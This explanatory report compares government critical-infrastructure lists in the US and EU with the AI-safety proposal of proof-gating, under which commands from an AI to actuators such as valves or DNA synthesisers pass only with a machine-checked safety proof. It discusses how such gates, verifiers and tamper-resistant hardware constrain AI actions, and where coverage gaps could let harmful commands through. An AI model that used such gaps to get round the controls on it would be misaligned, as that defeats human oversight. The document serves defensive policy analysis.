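# Critical-infrastructure designation as a model for choosing which systems should require safety proofs

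## What proof-gating is and why it needs a list

Governments designate critical infrastructure by listing sectors, organisations or equipment that the country depends on, and attaching duties or support to the listing. The United States names sixteen critical sectors. Other lists cover essential companies, banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, or the control centres of an electricity grid.

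Proof-gating is a proposal from AI safety research to let a command reach dangerous equipment only if a machine-checked proof shows that the command satisfies a stated safety rule. The gate is the hardware or software that checks the proof and passes or blocks the command. It controls access to an actuator, which is any device or system that turns a digital command into an effect in the world, such as a circuit breaker, a valve, a DNA synthesiser or a payment system. There are far too many actuators to gate them all, so somebody would have to decide which ones need a gate. Governments already make similar choices when they designate critical infrastructure, which is why this report compares the two.

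*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is an early and full statement of the proposal. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro runs Beneficial AI Research in California. They start by observing that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so controls can apply to the actions themselves. They think training models to behave well is valuable but inadequate, because anyone can use an openly released model maliciously.

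Tegmark and Omohundro's method builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. They extend this idea from programs to devices such as drones, robots and the chips that run AI. In what they call a "provable contract", secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the device acts.

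### One command, step by step

Take a gas tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar, with an AI in control of the inlet valve. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Before the AI does anything, engineers write down the safety rule, which is the 10-bar limit, and a description of how the tank behaves. With the valve fully open, pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second. It rises proportionally less when the valve is partly open and not at all when the valve is shut. The pressure sensor may be wrong by up to 0.2 bar. If the sensor reads p, and a command opens the valve to a fraction u for t seconds and then shuts it, the pressure can reach at most

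p + 0.2 + 0.5ut.

The sensor reads 7.0 bar, and the AI proposes to open the valve halfway for eight seconds. It sends a proof with the command. Pressure rises only while the valve is open, so it is highest at the end of the eight seconds. That highest value is at most 7.0 + 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 8), or 9.2 bar, which is below 10. The gate takes the reading directly from the sensor rather than from the AI. It checks that every line of the proof follows from the description of the tank or from an earlier line, and that the last line shows that this command meets the safety rule. The proof passes these checks, so the valve opens.

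Now suppose the AI asks for the valve to be fully open for eight seconds, either by mistake or because someone has told it to burst the tank. The bound comes to 11.2 bar. No valid proof of the 10-bar limit can be built from these premises, so any purported proof fails at some line and the valve stays shut. This holds regardless of who or what wrote the command, or why. Tegmark and Omohundro let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. They also want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it leaves nothing out.

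For a single tank, the proof is hardly necessary because the gate could do the arithmetic itself. Proofs become useful when the safe condition is hard to work out from scratch, as with a long programme of commands to hundreds of connected valves. The AI then searches for the proof, and the gate only has to check it. The gate also has to withstand physical attack, because an intruder who can rewire the valve can operate it without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that erases its own cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

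### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) places this scheme in a wider family of approaches. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the tank example, the world model is the statements about pressure and sensor error, the specification is the 10-bar limit, and the proof-checker serves as the verifier.

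The paper grades each component on a scale. World models range from none, through opaque simulators learned from data, to models formally verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for a person to read and check. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The tank's rule is fairly low on the specification scale, at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited and tractable properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

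A safety proof holds only relative to the world model, so its value depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a valid proof over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Some writers who worry about superintelligence do not ask for proofs that it would be good. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the reason that "we might be wrong about how the real world works". This objection is strongest against proofs about an AI's overall conduct, and weaker against a proof that a tank engineers understand well will stay within its pressure limit.

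Dalrymple and colleagues also use the word "gate". In their approach, an AI's output must pass formal verification, whereas older proposals for "boxing" an AI restricted the channels through which it could act. Their family of approaches includes proofs about a whole system before anyone deploys it. Proof-gating is narrower and requires a proof with each command.

One of their worked examples is a DNA synthesiser. The specification would reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and accept those that could benefit health, and the world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. Both are much harder to write than their equivalents for the filling rate of a tank. Elsewhere they list a more modest version, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, among the easier tasks. A machine may therefore warrant a gate well before anyone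 can write the full rule the gate should enforce.

### Why checking is cheap

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With a two-symbol alphabet, there are 2⁴⁰ strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion. Finding a proof of that length may require searching through those strings, while checking one requires only reading 40 symbols and confirming that each step obeys the rules of inference. Tegmark (2023), in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, compared this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and recognising one in your hand.

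The checker can also be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can closely inspect a program that short, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

Finding proofs remains the most demanding part, and the proposal gives that job to AI. If a 40-symbol proof can be split into two halves that a machine can search for separately, the machine has about two million candidates to search instead of a trillion. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI did not yet have all the capabilities they needed. In his November 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro wrote that AI systems were only then beginning to generate such proofs, and that he expected future systems to be superhuman at it. He also described blockchain methods that compress a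 long proof into a very short certificate, which would leave the gate even less to check.

A gate is still not cheap to install, because someone has to write the rule, build the world model for that type of equipment, and fit tamper-resistant hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro accept "possibly large amounts of expense" for the sake of survival, and compare figures of $1 trillion and $50 trillion with a world economy of $105 trillion. The cost depends mostly on how much equipment the requirement covers.

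### What the authors say about choosing equipment

Tegmark and Omohundro give an order of priority. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first, followed by the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. They include the second group because control over chips could limit how fast frontier AI advances. Other passages cover more systems. In their example of stopping a bioterrorist attack, checks apply to the AI that designs the molecule, the data-centre chips, the plants that make the chips, the DNA synthesiser, the drones that would spread the virus, and the social media accounts that would publicise the attack. They also say that critical infrastructure in general needs this kind of hardware.

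They want protection for "every sensitive device" and would place a legal duty on providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware", but they give no test for sensitivity or power. They model the politics on the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug meets safety standards before they sell it. Society would agree on the standards for AI, and hardware would enforce them automatically. But a drug regulator knows roughly what counts as a drug, and there is still no equivalent boundary for dangerous equipment.

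Dalrymple and colleagues come closer to a criterion when they write that above "some risk or capability thresholds" developers should carry the burden of demonstrating safety, but they leave the thresholds open. Their definition also requires the specification to encode criteria for the risk that society will accept, preferably after collective deliberation. These criteria determine how safe a system must be once the requirement applies to it, but they don't determine which systems it applies to.

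In their 2024 post *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro expect that an AI-powered attack on the power grid, the financial system or communication networks would create sudden political demand for secure infrastructure, and they advise preparing a strategy beforehand. In the comments, Omohundro added voting and banking to the list of vulnerable systems. He also wrote that the work needed now includes deciding which classes of attack to defend against and what the rules should guarantee, so he evidently regards the choice as open.

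Omohundro wrote in the same thread that an AI that cannot prove its program or control policy meets the safety requirements "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A reader replied that requiring this for every potentially dangerous application would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". The two positions are closer than they sound, because a requirement that covered a few thousand machines might be bearable even if one that covered every factory controller might not. Neither writer said what counts as a dangerous setting.

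In the November 2025 essay, Omohundro describes a provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and the software, hardware or networks it acts on. Omohundro suggests that bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, could write contracts for security and correctness that many users would share, but gives no criterion for deciding which equipment must comply with them.

### Loss harm and misuse harm

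Dalrymple and colleagues cite the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates US critical-infrastructure policy, to show why their methods matter for water supply, power grids, nuclear plants and dams. CISA describes critical infrastructure as assets whose "incapacitation or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose this description as a rule for placing gates.

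The wording describes loss harm, the harm that follows when a system stops working. A gate is meant to prevent misuse harm, which follows when a system works but carries out a hostile or mistaken command. If a DNA synthesiser in a small laboratory breaks, a few researchers wait for a repair or order their DNA elsewhere, but if a working one makes part of a dangerous virus for the wrong customer, the consequences could be catastrophic. A test based on incapacitation would miss this machine. It would also select a major road bridge, because losing it could paralyse a region, even though a fixed bridge takes no commands that a gate could check.

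The two kinds of harm often occur together. An attacker who orders hundreds of circuit breakers to open is misusing equipment that works as intended, and the public loses power. A list that ranks substations by how many people depend on them would probably cover those breakers, even though its drafters had only outages in mind. Such a list works least well for equipment that does harm by producing or releasing something, because its importance to daily life is a poor guide to its danger.

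Gates can cause harm too. If the valve in the example fed cooling water to a reactor, blocking a command could be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem with a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely disable while the car is moving. They call for a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. Whoever decides which equipment gets a gate therefore needs to know what happens when the equipment does the wrong thing and when it does nothing.

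### What to ask of a designation regime

A designation regime is the law and procedure by which a government puts sectors, organisations or equipment on a list that carries duties or support. Regimes can be compared by what they list, what test they use, who decides, who contests the result and when anyone revises it. Some regimes use a consequence threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of lost power. Others use a size rule based on an organisation's staff, turnover or assets, and others rely on an official's judgement. Some governments leave operators to work out whether they meet the criteria, which is called self-identification.

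None of the works above proposes using an official infrastructure list to decide where to place gates. Tegmark, Omohundro, and Dalrymple and colleagues have not made this comparison, and their proposals should not be read as implying it.

The unit of listing, meaning the kind of thing a list names, matters a lot for gates because each gate has to stand in front of a particular actuator. The unit may be a sector such as energy, an organisation such as an electricity company, a site such as a substation, a function such as keeping the grid's frequency stable, an activity such as synthesising DNA, or a control system. If a government lists an electricity company, the company's engineers still have to work out which of its breakers, valves and billing computers could do serious harm on command. If the government lists control systems, much of that work is already done, but the list misses a dangerous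 machine if nobody thought to include its owner.

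## How the United States names sectors and selects assets within them

The United States lists critical infrastructure in two stages. Presidents name sectors of the economy, and the Department of Homeland Security then tries to identify the assets, functions or organisations that matter most within them. Both stages start from a definition in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, which Congress passed shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

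### What the definition covers

The Act defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating for the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people. The word "virtual" means that both a dam and a control system can qualify, provided that losing them would do that much harm. The definition is still law, and later statutes and presidential directives have reused it many times.

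The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this way of thinking to wartime bombing. Allied planners in the Second World War looked for the industrial systems whose destruction would cripple the Axis economy. They had persistent trouble identifying them, and the enemy economy often absorbed raids that had hit their targets. In the late 1990s, American officials began to ask the same question about their own country. President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 (1998) covered systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", so it also selected systems by the effect of losing them.

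A test based on what would happen if an asset were lost still identifies some equipment that could do harm on command. A chlorine tank releases its chlorine if it bursts or if someone sends its valve a command to open. At dams and nuclear plants, the hazard is also already on site, so an official who asks what would happen if someone destroyed the place will probably find it. The test works badly for equipment that creates a hazard only on command, such as a DNA synthesiser.

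Other American lists use different words for the event that must cause the harm. The wordings below come from the Congressional Research Service and from *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| List or law | Unit of listing | Event that must cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructures Protection Act (2001) | Systems and assets | "incapacity or destruction" |
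| Executive Order 13636, section 9 (2013) | Organisations and their infrastructure | "a cybersecurity incident" |
| National Critical Functions (2019) | Functions | "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" |
| Systemically Important Entities (2024) | Organisations | "disruption or malfunction" |
| High Value Assets | Federal information systems and data | "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" |

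The wording for National Critical Functions comes closer to describing harm from misuse than the statute does. If an intruder changes the chemical dosing at a waterworks, the taps still run but the water is poisonous, which "corruption" describes better than "incapacity". "Malfunction", the term used for Systemically Important Entities, could also cover this case, although an engineer would not say that a circuit breaker had malfunctioned if it opened on a forged command, because it responded to the command as designed. The Congressional Research Service connects the functions wording with a concern for keeping services running, so its drafters may not have had misuse in mind.

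Section 9 selects infrastructure by the consequences of a cybersecurity incident, whether the incident stops the equipment or leaves it running dangerously. The definition of High Value Assets is closer still to what a safety-proof requirement needs, because it includes unauthorised use and modification, but it applies only to federal information systems and data. Both definitions leave gaps. A customer who orders a dangerous DNA sequence through the supplier's ordinary order form causes no cybersecurity incident. If a utility gives an AI valid credentials and the AI opens the wrong valve, the use is authorised, even though the harm is the same as if an intruder had opened it.

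### The sixteen sectors and what the label means

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 set the current list of 16 sectors in February 2013. Four provide what officials call lifeline functions: energy, water and wastewater, transportation, and communications. Three contain obviously hazardous sites: chemicals, dams, and the nuclear sector, which includes radioactive materials and waste as well as reactors. Critical manufacturing and the defence industrial base cover important factories. The other seven are information technology, financial services, health care and public health, food and agriculture, emergency services, commercial facilities, and government facilities.

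The sector system dates from the 1990s. A presidential commission set up in 1996 studied infrastructure and the emerging cyber threats to it, and the 1998 directive then gave each sector a lead federal agency. By 2004, the Department of Homeland Security was working with thirteen critical sectors and four groups of "key resources", seventeen headings in all, according to *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), a review by the department's Office of Inspector General. By 2013, postal services and national monuments had lost their separate headings and critical manufacturing had gained one, leaving sixteen.

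The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) replaced the 2013 directive in April 2024 and kept all sixteen sectors. A council of thirty departments and agencies had first reviewed the sectors and considered adding some, moving subsectors and changing boundaries, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) notes that the department had raised the possibility of space and bioeconomy sectors in 2022, but NSM-22 created neither.

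Designating these sectors mainly obliges the government to organise itself, and does not in itself oblige companies in them to do anything. Each sector has a Sector Risk Management Agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy or the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Public officials sit on one council and owners and trade associations on another, and companies take part voluntarily. Companies' duties come from other laws, including planned rules on reporting cyber incidents.

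NSM-22 moved away from this voluntary approach, which the Congressional Research Service dates to the Clinton administration. It directed agencies with regulatory powers to use them to set minimum security and resilience requirements, and called on agencies to propose any new powers they needed. Even then, being in a listed sector did not itself bring a company under an agency's regulatory power.

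The definition can have legal force when another law uses it or a similar one. Judges can impose heavier sentences for certain computer crimes that disrupt critical infrastructure. During a declared grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take protective measures. The law granting that power sets a lower bar for what counts as critical than the 2001 Act does, because losing the equipment need only "negatively affect" security, the economy, health or safety.

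An advisory list can become binding, as happened in some states during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, CISA published guidelines on critical workers to help states decide whom to exempt from workplace closures. The Congressional Research Service reports that some states wrote the guidelines into their own rules, which gave them legal status there, and that labour groups and local authorities contested some of the exemptions employers claimed. Using the sector list to place gates would be a similar change of purpose. The list was not drawn up to decide which machines need restraint, and a heading such as "energy" covers both a nuclear operator's electricity supplier and a small fuel depot.

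### From 160 sites to 77,069

The first attempt to select assets came in 2003, during the war in Iraq, when the Department of Homeland Security listed 160 sites where an attack could kill many people or do catastrophic economic damage. The Inspector General dates the list to that summer, while the Congressional Research Service (2006) dates it to the spring, as part of a security plan called Operation Liberty Shield. The list included chemical sites, nuclear plants, energy facilities and financial centres. Under pressure from Congress, the department expanded it to 1,849 sites later that year. Officials tried to rank these sites but decided the ranking was unreliable.

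The department then asked the states, first in 2003, to consider anything whose loss in an attack would be catastrophic in lives or money, and named some types of facility to look at. By February 2004, the combined list had 28,368 entries. A second request in July 2004 added 48,701 over the following year, and by January 2006 the National Asset Database held 77,069.

The Inspector General found 1,305 casinos, 163 water parks and 8 wind power plants among the database's entries. The first request had also produced Old MacDonald's petting zoo, Bean Fest, the Mule Day Parade and an insect zoo at a university. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state and about 50 per cent more than New York. It accounted for 65 per cent of the country's public-health entries. New York had 2 per cent of the banking and finance entries, ranking between North Dakota and Missouri. The database marked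 14 per cent of all entries as nationally significant and 42 per cent as not nationally significant, and the rest had no determination.

Vague instructions explain much of this, but the second request was far more specific. Its guidelines included these thresholds, all of them public:

- power stations above 2,000 megawatts whose loss would disrupt the regional grid
- refineries that can process more than 225,000 barrels a day
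- water treatment and supply systems serving more than a million people
- chemical sites where a release could kill or seriously injure people and more than 300,000 people live within 25 miles
- commercial centres whose loss would cost more than $10 billion, or which hold more than 35,000 people.

The department deliberately kept other criteria general, encouraged states to submit anything they thought important, and put every submission in the database. The thresholds therefore did little to limit the list. Of the 3,773 malls listed, only 399 exceeded the department's threshold of one million square feet.

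States also disagreed about what to list and what counted as one entry. California listed the whole Bay Area rapid transit system once, while New York listed 739 subway stations. Virginia listed 2,126 schools, while some other states left schools out because they did not know whether the department wanted them, although schools serve as shelters in natural disasters. Because of these differences, comparing the states' totals cannot show anything about risk.

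The department wanted 17 items of identification and location data for each asset, and only 2 of the 56 states and territories met the October 2004 deadline. Some had no database of their own to draw on, and others had laws against disclosing information about private property. Companies worried that competitors or lawyers might obtain the information they disclosed. Some state officials did not know that the 2003 request had put assets from their state into the national database, and one said the department should delete those entries.

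The department replied that critics had misunderstood the database. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure: The National Asset Database* reports the department's position that the database was an inventory from which officials could extract different lists for different purposes, not a list of the nation's most critical assets or the basis for handing out grants. The Inspector General accepted this distinction, and it has some merit, because an inventory that leaves out apparently minor sites could miss the one that a terrorist chooses. But the Inspector General pointed out that staff would have to filter out the same irrelevant entries for each analysis, and that these entries damaged confidence in the rest of the database. Grant managers made little use of it in 2005, partly because they did not trust it.

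Some of the 2004 thresholds would suit a list of gates better than the database they produced. The threshold for chemical sites depended on how many people a release could reach, whether the cause was an explosion or a command that opened a valve. The guidelines also had a heading for digital control systems, which is unusual because most infrastructure lists name sites or companies. But to qualify under that heading, a system needed access or control points on both coasts and throughout the country. A network that operated electronic billboards nationwide could therefore qualify, while the controller of a single large dam would not, although the dam itself might qualify under another heading.

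### Four tests for catastrophe

Congress responded in 2007 with a law requiring the department to maintain a national database and, separately, a prioritised list of assets whose destruction or disruption would have catastrophic national or regional effects. The department compiled the list through its National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which it had begun in 2006 and CISA later ran. States nominate assets each year, and federal staff decide whether they meet the criteria.

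The Program uses four consequence tests: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation, and damage to national security. An asset reaches Level 1, the higher of two levels, if its loss would exceed the minimum on at least two of the four. The department compares the consequences at this level with those of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September. The minimums are not public. GAO saw them but left them out of its review because the department had marked them "for official use only". The 2004 guidelines belonged to the earlier database, so they are not a substitute for these minimums. The list itself is classified.

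In May 2021, the list had 1,404 assets, 88 at Level 1 and 1,316 at Level 2. It was less than a fiftieth of the size of the 2006 database. Its criteria had the advantage of comparing a refinery with a hospital in the same terms, but they made nominations much harder to prepare. Since fiscal year 2018, states had nominated 421 assets, while the list had grown by a net 38. CISA rejected most nominations, usually because the state had not documented the economic loss or the evacuation time, or had not shown that the deaths would be "prompt". That last requirement would be hard to apply to a laboratory whose pathogen could cause an epidemic, since most of the deaths might come months after the release and far from the site.

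#### How assets qualify together

In 2008, Hurricanes Gustav and Ike damaged a group of refineries and caused a nationally significant shortage of petrochemicals. The department learned from this that considering assets only one at a time was too narrow. The Program therefore also accepts clusters of connected sites that would not qualify individually, because one event could disrupt them all.

Suppose the economic threshold were $1 billion (the real one is secret) and the failure of any one of forty pumping stations would cost $50 million. No station would meet the threshold alone, but if a single hurricane could flood all forty, they could meet it as a cluster, with losses of $2 billion. If the stations were instead in forty different towns and shared only a flawed model of controller, an attacker who exploited the flaw in one town after another would cause the same $2 billion of damage.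 But the criteria allowed for a single cyber incident, not a prolonged or cascading attack.

CISA officials raised this problem with GAO, citing large transformers on the electricity grid. Losing one might not matter much, because operators design the grid to cope, but an attacker who exploited a vulnerability common to several could cause regional or national damage. This is a serious weakness for gates, because software makes an attack easy to repeat, so the danger of a device depends partly on how many others accept the same command.

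#### Why states stayed away

Of 56 states and territories, 10 sent in nominations or updates in fiscal year 2017, 6 in 2018, 11 in 2019, 1 in 2020 and 14 in 2021. The 2020 figure means little because the department did not ask for updates that year. Participation in the other years was still low for an annual exercise, and CISA cannot compel a reply.

State representatives had told GAO in 2013 that preparing submissions took a huge number of hours away from more essential work. Some states said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed. A state that wants to list a water network must estimate how many people would die, how long others would have to leave their homes and how much money the region would lose. One CISA security adviser called the resulting estimates "a total guess" and said they were impossible to validate. Headquarters replied that regional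 staff only had to confirm that the sites were operating much as before.

States had a financial reason to take part because the Federal Emergency Management Agency included counts of listed assets in a formula for security grants, where they made up roughly 10 per cent. CISA officials said that this encouraged states to nominate assets on the borderline of the criteria. Paying operators to install gates could create a similar problem, since a subsidy would attract nominations for the equipment that is cheapest to fit rather than the most dangerous.

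#### Why few people used the list

Nine of the twelve CISA advisers and all ten of the infrastructure stakeholders whom GAO interviewed questioned the Program's relevance and usefulness. Only one of six state agencies and none of the four sector agencies used the list regularly. Three states found assets on it that they did not consider critical. Water-sector officials said the list had been no use in preparing for a major hurricane in 2017. It included major hospitals, but not the water systems without which the hospitals would have to evacuate.

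Twenty of twenty-five interviewees named cyberattacks among their most prevalent threats, and the criteria handled these poorly. A senior CISA official also said that the Program was no longer finding important assets the agency didn't already know about. That is a fair reason to spend less effort on it, but it also suggests that the earlier rounds were useful. CISA still used the list to find vulnerable sites in the path of an approaching hurricane, and officials said they had learned from the Program what would happen if particular assets failed.

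### Cyber risk, functions and entities

President Obama's Executive Order 13636 created a separate list in 2013, usually called the section 9 list. The order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult sector agencies and companies and identify, each year, the critical infrastructure where a cybersecurity incident could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. The list addresses one complaint about the Prioritization Program because it starts with cyber risk. But it is a list of organisations, so engineers still have to work out which controllers to protect.

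In 2019, CISA tried another approach and published 55 National Critical Functions, sorted under four verbs: connect (9 functions), distribute (9), manage (24) and supply (13). Typical functions are "distribute electricity", "transport materials by pipeline" and "provide medical care". CISA planned to break each function into subfunctions, then into the systems that perform them (public water systems for "supply water") and finally into physical assets (treatment plants). By October 2021, it had divided all 55 into subfunctions.

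The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and other fuels across the south-eastern United States, was a test of the method. CISA traced how a long shutdown would affect other functions. Storage tanks on the Gulf Coast would fill up, forcing refineries to slow down or stop, while reserves on the East Coast would run down. Demand would shift to road tankers, which were already short of qualified drivers. A list of important sites might well have included the pipeline, but it would not have shown these effects.

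Local officials found the functions harder to use. Only seven of the 25 people GAO interviewed knew of the framework and supported it, and most did not understand how it related to their work. Staff in one region complained that CISA had not ranked the 55 functions, so everything was equally critical. CISA replied that it had designed the framework for national and cross-sector analysis, and that people with local duties were the least likely to know it. Yet in its own 2020 analysis, CISA found that nearly 40 per cent of the functions were local, meaning that a disruption would not necessarily spread to a larger area.

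NSM-22 ordered CISA to identify Systemically Important Entities, organisations that control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant damage that spreads from one system to another. The memorandum did not mention the functions. CISA explains that sector agencies nominate entities and that the resulting list also satisfies section 9 of the 2013 order. The Congressional Research Service found that the memorandum gave federal agencies no standard measurements for choosing priority assets and set no deadline for the list. The memorandum did envisage consequences for listed entities, including risk-management requirements as well as information and support. The Trump administration has since begun to shift responsibility for infrastructure to the states, which leaves the list's future role unclear.

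### Starting from assets or from functions

American policy has moved back and forth between protecting critical assets and building resilience, which means keeping services going when parts of a system fail. President Bush's 2003 directive told agencies to identify and protect critical assets. The 2013 directive emphasised resilience and did not specifically require a list of assets. NSM-22 gave more weight to assets again. The Congressional Research Service treats the two approaches as overlapping, and federal programmes combine them.

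Starting from assets makes sense because protection applies to specific things, as when a guard stands at a particular site or a gate controls a particular valve or breaker. An asset list is also quick to consult in an emergency and can be short enough for someone to check. Its main weakness is that assets are assessed one at a time, or in clusters that a single event could disrupt, so it misses the hospital's dependence on the waterworks and the flaw that forty controllers share.

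Starting from functions makes such dependencies easier to find and encourages operators to build in spare capacity so that no single asset is indispensable. For loss harm, spare capacity can be better than guarding one vital pump, because a second pump keeps the water flowing if the first fails. It does much less for misuse harm. If either pump can overdose the water supply with chemicals, the second gives an attacker another way to do it. Similarly, ten DNA synthesisers are more resilient than one but give a malicious customer more places to try.

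Resilience planners also treat criticality as changing with circumstances. Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, a federal mapping database, includes truck-driving schools and cruise terminals because they may become important in an emergency. Listing them creates little burden when the listing imposes no duties. An operator could not install and remove gates that check safety proofs as easily as planners can change a list.

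Functions could still help engineers find equipment that needs a gate. GAO reports that fourteen of the sixteen sectors manage hazardous materials, and that some of them use similar equipment for this. An engineer who started from that function might find the same model of valve at an oil terminal and in a railway yard, and could write one safety rule for both.

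## How European law and US reporting rules select organisations by sector and size

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), selects organisations by what they do and how big they are. An organisation can usually establish both from its own records. This avoids the estimates of deaths and losses that American states struggled to produce for the national priority list. The directive, better known as NIS2 because it replaced an earlier one on network and information systems, requires the organisations it covers to manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. Each member state writes these duties into its own law.

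### How NIS2 classifies an organisation

The classification starts with what the organisation does. Annex I of the directive covers eleven sectors "of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II covers seven more: postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, certain kinds of manufacturing, digital providers such as online marketplaces, and research. An organisation must also be one of the types the annexes list for its sector. For electricity, these include suppliers, producers, and the operators of networks, markets and charging points, but not firms of electricians.

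NIS2 then applies a size test, using thresholds from a 2003 Commission recommendation that defines small and medium-sized enterprises. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet (the total value of its assets) of up to €10 million. A medium-sized enterprise exceeds those limits but has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Any bigger enterprise is large. For example, a firm with 20 staff and a turnover of €30 million is small if its assets are worth €9 million, but medium-sized if they are worth €15 million.

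The general rule combines the two steps:

| | Small | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I type | outside | important | essential |
| Annex II type | outside | important | important |

Essential and important organisations have the same basic duties, but authorities supervise the essential ones more closely. They can inspect an essential organisation at any time, whereas they generally act against an important one only when they have evidence of a breach. As a last resort, they can seek to have an essential organisation's chief executive temporarily banned from managing it.

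A company in a group normally has to include the staff and finances of linked companies when calculating its size, so a 15-person subsidiary of a multinational can be classed as large. Member states may make allowances if the subsidiary is independent, for instance because it runs its own computer networks.

Some organisations are in scope whatever their size. They include providers of public telecommunications, companies that issue digital certificates, central government bodies, and providers of the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. A DNS provider with six staff is essential. A member state can also bring in a small organisation of a type listed in the annexes if it meets one of four tests:

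- it is the country's only provider of a service that is essential to critical social or economic activities
- disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health
- disruption of its service could create a significant systemic risk, particularly across borders
- it has specific importance, nationally or regionally, for its sector or for others that depend on it.

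NIS2 leaves out public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement. It therefore does not cover a defence ministry that controls nuclear weapons, although Tegmark and Omohundro rank nuclear weapons as the first priority for gates.

### Three invented organisations

For example, an electricity company that runs the local distribution network for a large region, with 4,000 staff and a turnover of €3 billion, is classified as essential. Annex I names distribution system operators, and the company far exceeds the limits for a medium-sized enterprise. The classification applies to the whole company, not to particular equipment.

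A cloud provider with 60 staff, a turnover of €12 million and assets of €8 million is also one of the types listed in Annex I. Its 60 staff make it medium-sized, so it is an important entity. With the same staff but a turnover of €60 million and assets of €50 million, it would exceed both financial limits for a medium-sized company and become an essential entity.

The DNA synthesis firm makes DNA to order for laboratories and has 15 staff and a turnover of €3 million. Neither annex mentions DNA synthesis. The closest entry is chemicals in Annex II, which covers companies that manufacture "substances" as EU chemicals law defines them. Synthetic DNA probably fits that broad definition. A firm that developed its own medicines could come under health in Annex I, but this one only sells DNA. Even if the authorities accept the chemicals entry, the firm is too small to fall under NIS2.

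Its government could try to bring the firm within the law's scope through one of the four tests, but they suit it badly. Other companies sell DNA, so it is not the only provider. Two of the tests concern disruption of the firm's service, but a week's closure would affect few people, and delivering part of a dangerous virus on time does not disrupt the service. The fourth test does not mention disruption and leaves the most room for argument, but it depends on the firm's importance to its own sector or to others, and a firm can be dangerous without being important to any sector.

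If the firm grew to 60 staff, it would be classed as important, again assuming that the authorities treat DNA as a chemical substance. It would then have to secure its computers, which would make it harder for an intruder to take over the synthesisers. The general rule would never class it as essential, however large it grew, because it belongs to an Annex II type.

### Why Europe gave up national discretion

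The 2016 directive that NIS2 replaced had no such size rule for essential services. It listed seven sectors and left each member state to identify the "operators of essential services" within them. An operator had to provide a service essential to critical social or economic activities and dependent on network and information systems, and an incident had to be capable of disrupting that service significantly. States judged significance by factors such as the number of users or the operator's market share.

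The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) compared the results. The number of operators ranged from 20 in Cyprus to 10,897 in Finland, with an average of 633 among the 25 states that reported any. Finland skews that average because it identified a huge number of health-care operators under its method. Without Finland, the average is about 205. Larger countries tended to list more operators, but population explained only part of the difference. Estonia, with 1.3 million people, listed 137 operators, while France, with about fifty times as many people, listed 127. The Netherlands listed 42 and Portugal 1,250. Among the states that listed any banks, the number listed ranged from 0.07 to 51 per million inhabitants.

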